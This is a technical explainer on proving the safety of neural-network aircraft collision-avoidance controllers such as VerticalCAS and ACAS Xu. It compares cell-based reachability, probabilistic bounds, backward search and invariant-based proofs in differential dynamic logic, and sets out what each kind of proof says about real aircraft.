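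The first stage involves only the networks. For each cell and each of the nine advisories, a network verifier such as Reluplex or ReluVal checks whether the network gives that advisory at any state in the cell. This produces a list of possible advisories for each cell.

The second stage tracks only the aircraft. The program marks the starting cells as reachable. For each reachable cell and each advisory on its list, it computes bounds on where the aircraft can be one second later, and marks every cell that overlaps those bounds. It repeats this until τ = 0, then checks whether any reachable cell has the intruder within 100 ft.

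Separate bounds on altitude and climb rate would form a rectangle, and no aircraft could reach some of its corners, because a pilot who pulls up harder gains both height and climb rate. In Julian and Kochenderfer's second study, a third bound removes those corners. Adding twice the altitude equation to the climb-rate equation cancels the acceleration:

2h(k+1) + ḣ₀(k+1) = 2h(k) − ḣ₀(k)

The right-hand side depends only on the present cell, so its limits there also apply to the left-hand side.

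Because the stages are separate, the results of the first, which takes the most computation, stay valid when the assumptions about the pilot change. An engineer can therefore try many pilot models without verifying the networks again.

### Two seconds with a few cells

Suppose cells are 50 ft high and 10 ft/s wide, and two seconds remain. To keep the numbers round, assume the pilot accelerates upwards at exactly 10 ft/s² after CL1500 and holds the current rate after COC. One cell is reachable at τ = 2, with the intruder 150 to 200 ft below and the ownship descending at 10 to 20 ft/s. The advisories in this example are invented.

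| τ | h in the cell (ft) | Climb rate (ft/s) | Possible advisories | h one second later (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −200 to −150 | −20 to −10 | CL1500 | −195 to −135 |
| 1 | −200 to −150 | −10 to 0 | CL1500 | −205 to −145 |
| 1 | −150 to −100 | −10 to 0 | CL1500 or COC | −155 to **−95** or −150 to **−90** |

The altitudes in the first row overlap two cells at τ = 1, so both cells count as fully reachable. One of them leads to altitudes within 100 ft of the intruder at τ = 0, so the proof fails.

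But no aircraft gets that close. In the worst case, the ownship starts 150 ft above the intruder, descending at 20 ft/s. It is 135 ft above the intruder at τ = 1 and 125 ft above at τ = 0, even if the second advisory is COC. The false alarm occurs because the method rounds −135 ft outwards to the cell edge at −100 ft. With cells 25 ft high, it would round only to −125 ft. The computed separation at τ = 0 would then be at least 115 ft, and the proof would succeed.

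Smaller cells tend to have shorter lists of possible advisories. But halving each cell's altitude and climb-rate ranges quadruples the number of cells, so Julian and Kochenderfer use thin cells near the intruder's altitude and thicker ones farther away.

### The two proofs

| | 20-unit networks | 25-unit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude ranges × climb-rate ranges | 230 × 43 | 380 × 43 |
| τ | 41 single values | 40 ranges of one second |
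| Cells | 3.65 million | 653,600 |
| Verifier | Reluplex | ReluVal |
| Questions to the verifier | 32.8 million | 52.5 million |
| Processor time | 175 CPU-hours | 5.54 CPU-hours |
| Acceleration after COC (ft/s²) | −4.0 to 4.0 | −3 to 3 |
| Acceleration after CL1500 (ft/s²) | 8.05 to 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Acceleration after SCL1500 (ft/s²) | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| NMAC reachable at τ = 0 | no | no |

The two studies' published cell counts are not comparable because the first study counts each cell once for every previous advisory and the second does not. Counted the first way, the second study has about 5.9 million cells. ReluVal took about 0.4 milliseconds per question and Reluplex about 19 milliseconds, although they worked on different networks and cells.

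In both studies, the reachable set splits in two as τ falls. The ownship climbs away from the intruder in one part and descends away from it in the other. By τ = 0 there is a gap around the intruder, which in the second study extends at least 390 ft on either side.

This proof covers 40 steps, because τ starts at 40 and falls by one each second. It does not cover an intruder that first appears at τ = 20 close to the ownship's altitude, unless an encounter that started at τ = 40 can lead to the same state. The second study does allow for intruders that enter from above or below with less time left, by adding the highest and lowest cells to the reachable set at every step. It also continues past τ = 0, holding τ at zero, because an intruder flying alongside the ownship could stay close horizontally. The reachable set stopped changing after another 29 seconds, so the claim that the ownship stays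 safe from then on rests on induction rather than a fixed number of steps.

The property also differs from the benchmark's. Julian and Kochenderfer test for an NMAC only at τ = 0, so the ownship may cross the intruder's altitude before then. Their starting set includes intruders at exactly the ownship's altitude, 40 seconds away, so it would make no sense to ban the unsafe altitude band at every step.

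That is why networks of the same design can pass this check and fail the benchmark. The benchmark's starting states might not occur in an encounter that begins at τ = 40. An ownship descending steadily at 22.5 ft/s would have been about 470 ft above the intruder at τ = 40. It would reach the benchmark's start only if it received COC for the next 15 seconds, and the networks might well have alerted the pilot before then.

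### How much can the pilot's response vary?

For the second study, Julian and Kochenderfer computed a new score table that assumes a wide range of accelerations in response to each advisory, from 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² after CL1500. They started the proof with a single value near the middle of that range, then widened the allowed accelerations by δ in both directions, for every advisory, until an NMAC became reachable.

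| δ (ft/s²) | Acceleration after CL1500 (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 | yes |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | 375 | yes |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 | yes |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | 200 | yes |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 | no |

The proof for δ = 5 holds by a margin of only a foot, but its acceleration ranges contain every value on the benchmark's list and every value in between, so it does not depend on limiting the pilot to three choices. The ranges also contain all the accelerations assumed in the score table, except after COC, where the table allows up to 10.7 ft/s² and the proof only up to 8 ft/s².

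The failure at δ = 6 may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation. The car-in-the-valley problem in Julian and Kochenderfer's first study gives an idea of how much this can matter. They added a disturbance to the car's engine, whose full power is 1, and proved that the car always reaches the goal for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the engine, the car reached the goal for disturbances below 0.5. The proof therefore covered about half the range in which the controller appeared to work.

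The first VerticalCAS study's guarantee no longer holds if the pilot can accelerate at up to g/2, or 16.1 ft/s², which the second study allows. Harder pull-ups can help, but a wider range of pilot responses also widens the range of states the networks must handle. The networks, score tables and cells all changed between the studies, so it is not clear which of these changes explains the difference.

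### A pilot who reacts late

All these pilots respond immediately. To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any of the advisories from the last three seconds. The program must then store the sequences of recent advisories that led to each cell, and there could be as many as 9³ = 729 of them.

With this delay, an NMAC is reachable in both studies. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the networks advise a descent. The pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, so the ownship passes above the intruder. The networks then advise a climb, but the pilot is just starting to follow the earlier advisory to descend. This can repeat until τ reaches zero.

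The pilot in this example can choose a different delay each second and so may follow the advisories out of order, unlike a pilot who is always exactly three seconds late. Because the proof has to cover every choice of delays, it also covers the pilot with a constant delay.

Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee without retraining the networks. They added a rule that allows one reversal per encounter. If the networks output a second reversal, the system repeats the previous advisory. With this rule, no NMAC is reachable at τ = 0 despite the three-second delay. ACAS X can impose a similar restriction with an *online cost*, a penalty added to an advisory's score during flight.

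The second study tested the delay only with δ = 0, so its proofs do not cover a pilot who is both late and imprecise. The rule is also easier to satisfy here than in flight, because the intruder never changes altitude. If the intruder started to climb or descend, a second reversal could be the right advice.

### Sensor error and cheaper alerts

Julian and Kochenderfer tried two further changes only on HorizontalCAS, a companion system that issues left and right turn advisories to the ownship. In this system, τ is the time until vertical separation is lost. It starts at 80 s, and the two aircraft must be at least 500 ft apart horizontally when it reaches zero. The ownship flies at a fixed 200 ft/s and the intruder at a fixed 185 ft/s. The analysis is much larger than the vertical one, with 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 CPU-hours.

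If both aircraft turn exactly as assumed, the proof guarantees a separation of 1046 ft, but even a slight variation in the turn rates makes an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer dealt with this by lowering the penalty for alerting, which was there to keep alerts infrequent. They then recomputed the score table with the new rewards and trained new networks on it. These networks remain provably safe when each aircraft's turn rate varies by 0.2 degrees per second either way, but they alert earlier and more often.

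To account for sensor error, they enlarged each cell before checking which advisories were possible in it. If the measured position may be wrong by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, the network might receive any state in the enlarged cell as input. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long on these cells, and the proof failed. In many cells, both a strong left and a strong right turn were now possible whatever the previous advisory, so the system could keep reversing the turn until the aircraft met.

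Julian and Kochenderfer suggest a larger penalty for reversals, or the same limit on reversals as in the vertical case, but do not report testing either. Their introduction lists sensor error among the uncertainties under which the method can prove safety, which is more than this experiment shows. None of these studies includes a check of VerticalCAS with sensor error.

### An upper bound on the probability of an NMAC

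A yes-or-no check treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of bad responses the same as a common one. This is a problem when the intruder can also manoeuvre, because some combination of accelerations will almost always bring the aircraft together. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) assigns probabilities to the accelerations and computes an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

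Their VerticalCAS networks take the intruder's vertical rate as a fourth input. The intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability each second. The ownship's pilot responds to advisories one second late and sometimes incorrectly. After the climb advisory CL1500, for example, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2.

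The calculation again uses cells and lists of possible advisories. Write P(c) for the bound in cell c. It is 1 for every cell that overlaps an NMAC at τ = 0. For the other cells,

P(c) = max Σ pᵢ · max P(c′)

The sum covers the possible combinations of accelerations, each with probability pᵢ. For each combination, the inner maximum takes the most dangerous cell c′ that the encounter could enter. The outer maximum takes the most dangerous advisory on the cell's list. Because both maximums use the worst case, the true probability can't be higher than P(c).

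This example leaves out the intruder's acceleration, and its bounds for the next cells are invented. The previous advisory was CL1500, and the network may now give CL1500 or COC. In either case, the pilot, who responds late, is still responding to the earlier CL1500.

| Pilot's acceleration | Probability | Worst next cell if the new advisory is CL1500 | Worst next cell if it is COC |
|---|---|---|---|
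| g/3 upwards | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| g/2 upwards | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| g/3 downwards | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.063 | 0.086 |

The cell's bound is 0.086, even if the network gives COC in only a small part of it.

### Tightening the bound

The error from these pessimistic choices adds up over 40 steps, and with large cells the bound becomes useless. Katz and colleagues reduce the error by splitting cells where it matters.

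Before the calculation starts, they split any cell with more than one possible advisory until each piece has only one or reaches a minimum size. To save time, they first evaluate the network at the cell's corners. If two corners give different advisories, they split the cell without calling the verifier. On the full problem, this took 11 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for a version that always splits along every dimension and an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

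During the calculation, they also split cells whose possible next cells have very different bounds. A smaller threshold for this difference leads to more splitting. They tested the effect on a simplified problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s:

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time (s) | Highest bound at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
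| Next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1546 | 0.0305 |
| As above, and advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6336 | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and aircraft, so the bound falls from 100% to less than 3% only because the cells are smaller. A high bound on its own is therefore poor evidence of danger.

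The calculation for the full problem, with all intruder rates, took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0605 from any state at τ = 40. If both aircraft start in level flight with COC as the previous advisory, it is at most 0.0473.

The cell with the highest bound has both aircraft descending fast, the ownship at 99 to 100 ft/s and the intruder at 77 to 78 ft/s, with the intruder about 660 ft below. If neither changed its rate, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude and be about 200 ft below it at τ = 0. Some of the bound may reflect this danger. But the cell is also at the edge of the range of climb rates, and in early experiments Katz and colleagues found most of the over-approximation error at high rates.

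Katz and colleagues judged how loose the bound is by comparing it with 1,000 simulations from each of a set of starting points and with a similar calculation for the original score table. The bound was never below either estimate and followed both fairly closely. Neither estimate is guaranteed, because the simulations are a sample and the table calculation interpolates between entries. They expect that more computing time would lower the bound further.

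Even a perfectly tight value would depend on the assumed pilot, who accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time after every advisory except COC. It would also give the risk from the worst starting state rather than the average risk of an encounter. However, the method has exposed at least one real fault, an error in the limits used to generate the networks' policy. It came to light early in the work, and Katz and colleagues say they might otherwise have missed it.

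### Searching backwards from a collision

Most closed-loop checks of ACAS Xu, the related horizontal system, cover only selected scenarios, as the VerticalCAS benchmark does. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the whole operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1200 ft/s. They assumed perfect sensors, exact and immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

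The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all the collision states into small sets and computes exactly which states could have led to each set one second earlier. It keeps only the states where the networks would have given the command needed to reach that set, then repeats the process. There is a path to a collision if a chain of these states leads back to the start of an encounter, where the intruder is just outside the system's range of 60,760 ft. If every chain ends before reaching such a start, no encounter can lead to a collision.

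Bak and Tran find which states would have produced the command by rounding the network's inputs (position, heading and speeds) to a grid. All states that round to the same grid point receive the same advice, so the network needs to run only once per point. This method needs no network verifier and works for networks of any size or type. However, a proof applies only to the system with rounding. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran therefore replay the encounter without rounding and refine the grid if the collision disappears.

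The first search covered 1,267,200 sets of collision states and usually found a real violation in less than a minute. In one encounter, the intruder comes from behind and the ownship is already moving out of its path, but the networks turn the ownship back into that path. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Batches of 1.5 million runs averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing.

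Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies at 1000 to 1200 ft/s. The proof took about 32 minutes and does not cover the original system, in which they found a collision at 964 ft/s.

They also ran their method with the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for HorizontalCAS. It proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two CPU-hours if all of them were busy. The cell method took 227 CPU-hours. The cell method's proof also covers networks without rounding, though those networks are smaller.

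Much of this would carry over to VerticalCAS. For a known acceleration, the equations of motion are just as easy to run backwards:

ḣ₀(k) = ḣ₀(k+1) − ḧ₀(k)

h(k) = h(k+1) + ḣ₀(k+1) − ½ ḧ₀(k)

The search would start from altitudes within 100 ft at τ = 0 and could go back at most 40 steps, because τ has a maximum of 40. Rounding to 10 ft and 1 ft/s would leave about 19 million inputs across the nine networks, few enough to evaluate them all. The pilot's response would be harder to handle, because VerticalCAS allows a range of accelerations, whereas ACAS Xu's ownship turns at one exact rate for each command. Each state would therefore have many possible predecessors instead of one per command. Bak and Tran did not try the vertical system.

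Their results also show that the choice of starting states can affect whether a network passes. The same ACAS Xu networks pass at one pair of speeds, at least with rounding, but fail within a minute over the full range.

### When both aircraft manoeuvre

In the model used by Katz and colleagues, the intruder changes its vertical rate at random, regardless of what the ownship does. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) adapts the system of Akintunde and colleagues in which both aircraft carry VerticalCAS. It treats the encounter as a game and computes *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither pilot can gain by changing strategy alone.

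When both pilots follow such strategies, the aircraft reach a safe separation in fewer steps than in a worst-case analysis, where the ownship's pilot must assume the intruder works against them. Yan and colleagues compute this for one fixed starting state at a time. Their computation gives good strategies for two cooperative pilots, but no guarantee for pilots who choose differently. It also leaves open whether a proof over all starting states is possible when both aircraft manoeuvre.

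## Can safety be proved without a time limit?

A system that is safe for ten steps may fail at the eleventh. Proving safety over a longer horizon still leaves the steps after it unchecked, and some systems have no natural last step. A car's cruise control, for example, has to be safe however long the trip is. In VerticalCAS, τ counts down from at most 40 s, so most encounters end. But two aircraft flying almost side by side can stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally long after τ reaches zero.

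### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety in every case when the number of steps is unlimited, because a system of this kind can simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one of them. At each step it writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes its internal state. The simulation represents the tape on each side of the head as a single real number whose digits are the symbols.

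Decimal digits make this easy to follow. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the cells to the left of the head contain 1 and 1, and those to the right contain 2, 0 and 1. Then the left number is L = 0.11 and the right number is R = 0.201. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right,

- the new L is (0 + 0.11)/10 = 0.011;
- the new symbol under the head is 2, the first digit of R;
- the new R is 10 × 0.201 − 2 = 0.01.

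Given the first digit of R, each update is linear. A piecewise linear function can find that digit, because numbers made only of the digits 0, 1 and 2 fall into three separate ranges, which start at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Either a ReLU network or the environment can therefore carry out these computations, with almost nothing left for the other to compute.

The resulting system has one starting state and follows one path. It never reaches the state "halted" if and only if the machine never halts, so no general test for permanent safety can exist.

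The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all systems, but particular systems can still be proved safe. For example, a program that only loops forever clearly never halts, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

### A region that the system never leaves

Proofs without a time limit usually rely on an *invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no step leading out of it. By induction, the system then stays safe forever, so there is no need to follow it forward in time.

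*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, introduces the idea with a car that approaches another car ahead. Let p be the gap between them, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking. The car can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2·B·p

and this, together with p > 0, is the invariant. Their experiments use B = 100 and a new decision every 0.1 time units. A car with a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25 needs 25²/200 = 3.125 to stop, so it is inside the region. If it coasts until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 2.5 at the same speed, and a collision is unavoidable. Braking is therefore allowed in this state and coasting is not.

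Such a rule is called a *control envelope*. It lets the controller choose among the permitted actions, for instance to improve comfort or fuel economy. The safety proof covers every controller that follows the rule, so for a neural network we only need to check that it never chooses a forbidden action inside the region.

### Safe regions for ACAS X advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out such regions for ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). They assume that the aircraft close at a constant horizontal velocity and that the intruder keeps its vertical rate. In their simplest model, the pilot reacts at once and the system never gives COC. Each advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever.

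For a climb advisory, the pilot has to accelerate upwards at a or more until the climb rate reaches the target v_lo, and must then keep at least that rate. The lowest path that this permits, measured from the ownship's present altitude, is

- v·t + ½·a·t² until the climb rate reaches v_lo;
- v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a) from then on,

where v is the present climb rate. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. An intruder above the path doesn't count as safe, because the pilot may climb as hard as the aircraft allows.

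The benchmark's descent at −22.5 ft/s passes this test easily. With CL1500, a = g/4 and τ = 25 s, the lowest path is 485 ft above the starting altitude when horizontal separation ends, which puts it 614 ft above an intruder that started 129 ft below. The same encounter fails the benchmark, which applies the unsafe altitude band at every step. With τ = 3 s, CL1500 would fail this test too.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the regions correct in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. A formula p → [α]q means that if p holds at the start, q holds after every run of the program α. Here α is a loop in which the system keeps the current advisory or picks a new one that passes the region test, the pilot picks an acceleration, and the aircraft move according to differential equations. The loop may repeat any number of times, so the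 theorem has no time limit. It also rules out an NMAC at every instant, not only at whole seconds. A program called KeYmaera X checks the proof.

ACAS X engineers found the condition too strict because the system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger persists. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added the weaker notion of a safeable advisory. They also proved a version with a delayed pilot response, in which the system may give "clear of conflict" (COC) as long as some advisory would still be safe after the delay. Julian and colleagues later applied the notion of a safeable advisory to networks.

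They then tested the score table of a development version of ACAS X at 648 billion points, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory met it. The strict condition had about 15 billion counterexamples, even though that check covered only states with COC as the previous advisory. The safeable condition had between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

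In one of the strict counterexamples, which is easy to check by hand, the ownship climbs at 33 ft/s, and the intruder, 600 ft above, descends at 25 ft/s. Horizontal separation ends after 17.5 s. Without an advisory, the ownship would by then be 415 ft above the intruder. The table advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4 and gets no further advisory, the intruder is only 95 ft above the ownship when horizontal separation ends. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

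This check was a test rather than a proof, because it covered only the points in the ACAS X table, and ACAS X interpolates between them. A network verifier can cover every state between those points.

### Straight lines for curved regions

In 2019, Julian and colleagues applied the safeable regions to the VerticalCAS networks. The aircraft stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for 1000/r_v seconds, where r_v is the closing speed. Because the networks receive τ but not r_v, Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation.

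Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, but the edges of the regions are parabolas that depend on the climb rate. Julian and colleagues divided the climb rates into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s and used the least favourable rate in each. They replaced the parabolas with straight segments, placed so that the search covers the whole unsafeable area. They also cut that area into slices that Reluplex can search one at a time. The search took 11 hours on nine threads.

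In 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples, about two thirds, the network gives COC although another advisory would be safeable. When the previous advisory was also COC, these cases are most common around τ = 7 s.

The straight segments did not cause the counterexamples. In a second experiment with 143,048 queries, Julian and colleagues varied the length of the segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and drew them on either side of the curve. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time.

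A more basic problem is that no approximation can satisfy the property. In some places, the area where a climb is unsafeable touches the area where a descent is unsafeable at a single point. The network has to switch from climb to descend exactly there, because switching a fraction of a foot too early or too late produces a counterexample, and no other advisory would be safeable nearby. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch, but they had not yet tested this.

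### From a proof about aircraft to a question about a network

Teuber and colleagues automated the step from the region to the network. They start from a control envelope already proved safe in dL. An existing method, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that is true only if the envelope permits a given decision in the current state. For the car, the envelope permits coasting for a time T if v² < 2·B·(p − v·T).

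The question for the network is then

Is there a state in the invariant where the network's decision makes this formula false?

If there is no such state, the closed loop is safe forever. Teuber and colleagues prove this by writing the network as a program in dL, so the conclusion is a theorem in the same logic as the original safety proof. Checking whether such a state exists involves only a single evaluation of the network, however long the system runs.

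For VerticalCAS they use the strict regions of Jeannin and colleagues, including the invariant. The resulting conditions contain squares and products, and they combine up to 112 separate inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a simple arrangement. A method called Mosaic bridges the gap:

1. It adds straight-line bounds around every curved condition.
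2. It divides the possible inputs into pieces that do not overlap and collects all the forbidden outputs for each piece.
3. It gives the linear part of each piece to an existing verifier, nnenum, which returns every region of inputs where the network appears to break the rule.
4. It checks each of those regions against the original curved condition.

Step 2 matters because multiplying out the "and"s and "or"s could produce up to 39 trillion queries for one of the VerticalCAS networks. Mosaic needs about 19,000, since it does not analyse the same inputs again for every forbidden output.

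Step 4 removes the false alarms that the straight lines cause. For closing speeds between 20 and 30, for example, the line 50v − 600 lies on or above v². At v = 25 it gives 650 instead of 625, so the car appears to need a gap of 3.25 instead of 3.125. An apparent violation at a gap between those two values may be false. Within each region that nnenum returns, the network is a single linear function, so an exact solver can test the curved condition with only the network's few inputs as unknowns, instead of also having to handle every hidden unit. When Teuber and colleagues gave the car problem directly to six general-purpose solvers, none solved it.

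Step 4 therefore makes the method complete as well as sound.

### Results for a level intruder

Teuber and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called N³V, which is unrelated to the competition tool NNV. They ran it on the larger VerticalCAS networks, with 45 units per layer, for a level intruder. These are the results for each previous advisory, with times in hours on a laptop processor:

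| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | First counterexample | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| DND | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| DES1500 | unsafe | 5.45 | 0.04 | 49,428 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 0.08 | 34,658 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 0.97 | 5,360 |
| SCL1500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 0.36 | 11,323 |
| SDES2500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 1.39 | 5,259 |
| SCL2500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 0.53 | 7,846 |

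The total is about 28 hours, but the verdicts alone would have taken four hours. The rest went into listing every region where a network breaks the rule. The regions differ in size, so their number is a poor measure of how much of the input space is unsafe.

The verdict for DNC needed the exact check in step 4, because the straight-line bounds alone left false alarms. The two safe verdicts ignore COC, both as an advisory the networks may give and as a previous advisory, and each verdict covers only one network. If the DNC network advises CL1500, the CL1500 network runs next, and that network can give a forbidden advisory. The results therefore do not prove that an encounter beginning with DNC stays safe forever. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for DNC and DND too.

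### A climb that turns into a descent

In one counterexample, the previous advisory is to climb at least 1500 ft/min, and the network then advises SDES1500, the strengthened descent. An NMAC follows six seconds later.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s, the intruder is level at the same altitude, and τ = 6 s. If the ownship keeps climbing, it is 150 ft above the intruder when horizontal separation ends. If the pilot instead follows SDES1500 at g/3, the ownship keeps rising for more than 2 s, then sinks back to its starting altitude at 4.7 s. At 6 s it is 33 ft below the intruder.

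Julian and colleagues had already found this pattern in networks of the same design. In 117 of their 361 counterexamples with CL1500 as the previous advisory, the advisory switches to SDES1500.

Five of the six encounters that Teuber and colleagues print for a level intruder are reversals. In the sixth, according to its caption, SDES2500 follows SDES2500. This is hard to reconcile with the envelope, which always lets the system keep an advisory that is already safe, so the caption may be a misprint.

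### What a counterexample means

The reversal example also shows that an advisory judged "unsafe" can still be corrected in time. SDES1500 broke the rule because it was unsafe to follow for ever. Suppose the system changes its advice again after one second, from SDES1500 to SCL1500. By then the ownship has risen about 20 ft and is still climbing at 14 ft/s. Accelerating upward at g/3, it soon climbs at 25 ft/s again, and it is 139 ft above the intruder when horizontal separation ends.

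A counterexample from N³V is thus an advisory that leaves the proved region. It leads to an NMAC only if later advisories fail to correct it. The encounter may also never arise, because the check covers every state in the invariant, including any that aircraft would never reach. Jeannin and colleagues showed that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. So although N³V decides exactly whether a network obeys the conditions, they may be stricter than safety requires.

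By contrast, a counterexample from the benchmark is a run that can occur in the model, though it need not end in an NMAC.

| | Benchmark, all pilot choices | N³V |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | four segments of 4 ft, τ = 25 s | every state in the invariant, τ from 6 to 40 s |
| Previous advisory at the start | COC | any except COC |
| Pilot's acceleration | up to three listed values | any value at or above a minimum |
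| Pilot's reaction | immediate | immediate |
| Intruder | level | level |
| COC during the encounter | included | ignored |
| Requirement | outside the band at steps 1 to 10 | no NMAC at any time |
| Counterexample | a run that enters the band | an advisory outside the envelope |

The pilot in the right-hand column has more freedom because the regions also allow for every stronger response. That makes a proof more valuable and a counterexample easier to find. It also means that neither "safe" verdict implies the other.

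Julian and Kochenderfer's cell-based proof showed no reachable NMAC for a level intruder, yet N³V can find thousands of unsafe regions. The results differ because Julian and Kochenderfer analysed smaller networks, followed only encounters that begin at τ = 40 s, and let later advisories correct earlier ones.

### When the unlimited check is cheaper

A bounded check has to account for one network evaluation per step and for combinations of pilot choices that multiply with each step. The invariant avoids both problems. The envelope needs to be proved safe only once, and after retraining, only the network check has to be rerun. However, that check must cover the whole invariant, which may involve many different pieces of the network.

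The bounded check is much faster on the benchmark's small segments, where VenMAS needed 0.48 seconds for step 10 at −19.5 ft/s. But each segment has a single climb rate, so no number of them can cover a continuous range. The closest comparison over the full range for a level intruder is the cell-based proof, which took 5.54 CPU-hours. N³V would have needed four hours on a multi-core processor for its verdicts, on larger networks. The networks and properties differ too much to say which approach is faster.

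Teuber and colleagues compared N³V directly with closed-loop tools, but on the car problem rather than VerticalCAS:

| Tool | Share of states checked | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 | safe for 0.1 time units |
| JuliaReach | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| CORA | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| POLAR, another reachability tool | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| N³V | 100% | 124 | safe without a time limit |

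The difference is large, but the table slightly overstates N³V's advantage. N³V's time of 124 seconds is for a network that Teuber and colleagues had retrained using earlier counterexamples, while they write that the other tools ran on the original network. N³V took 87 seconds to find the original network unsafe. Even the retrained network is unsafe at gaps below 0.08, so the proof covers slightly less than 100% of the states.

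They also tried to use NNV to show that the car never leaves the invariant region, which would have proved safety without a time limit. NNV accepts only linear conditions, so they had to leave out states near the region's curved edge. These are the most dangerous states, because the car has barely enough room to stop. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" part of the range even for the original network, despite known counterexamples.

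These difficulties come from the car's continuous motion and the curved edge of its invariant. The VerticalCAS benchmark has neither, and CORA decides every case it attempts there. The abstract's claim that the method "significantly outperforms" closed-loop tools therefore depends on the results for the car.

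## What do these proofs say about a real aircraft?

A closed-loop proof establishes only that the ownship keeps its distance if the aircraft, the pilot and the intruder behave as the model assumes. Checking whether they do so in flight requires measurements and tests.

The model also represents a research system, VerticalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer call a notional example inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa. The systems that regulators have accepted contain none of its networks. Verifying or falsifying the −22.5 ft/s descent therefore provides no evidence for or against equipment in service.

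*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares VerticalCAS with the ACAS Xa standard. The standard allows for vertical rates up to 10,000 ft/min, while the VerticalCAS table stops at 6,000. The standard also has about 14 types of advisory instead of nine, and its record of the previous advisory includes coordination with the other aircraft. With similar spacing, a table covering the standard's full ranges would have about 130 million states for each previous advisory, compared with 4 million in VerticalCAS.

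### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

Only one of the benchmark's four descents, the one at −19.5 ft/s, is safe whatever the pilot chooses. Hand arithmetic shows that a small change is enough to overturn that result. The figures below assume a start 129 ft above the intruder, CL1500 at every step and the weakest permitted pull-up, g/4.

| Change to the model | Smallest separation (ft) | Step |
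|---|---|---|
| None | 106.1 | 2 |
| Intruder climbs steadily at 300 ft/min | 91.7 | 3 |
| Intruder starts level and accelerates upwards at g/8 | 81.8 | 5 |
| Ownship is 10 ft lower than measured | 96.1 | 2 |
| Pilot reacts one second late | 86.6 | 3 |

**Level intruder.** The encounter can become unsafe if the intruder does not fly level. A steady intruder climb above about 135 ft/min is enough, and the VerticalCAS score table assumes intruder accelerations of up to g/8. A pilot who pulled up at g/3 from the start would barely stay out of the band in both of the table's intruder cases. But the benchmark networks have no input for the intruder's vertical rate, so they cannot use it to issue a stronger advisory.

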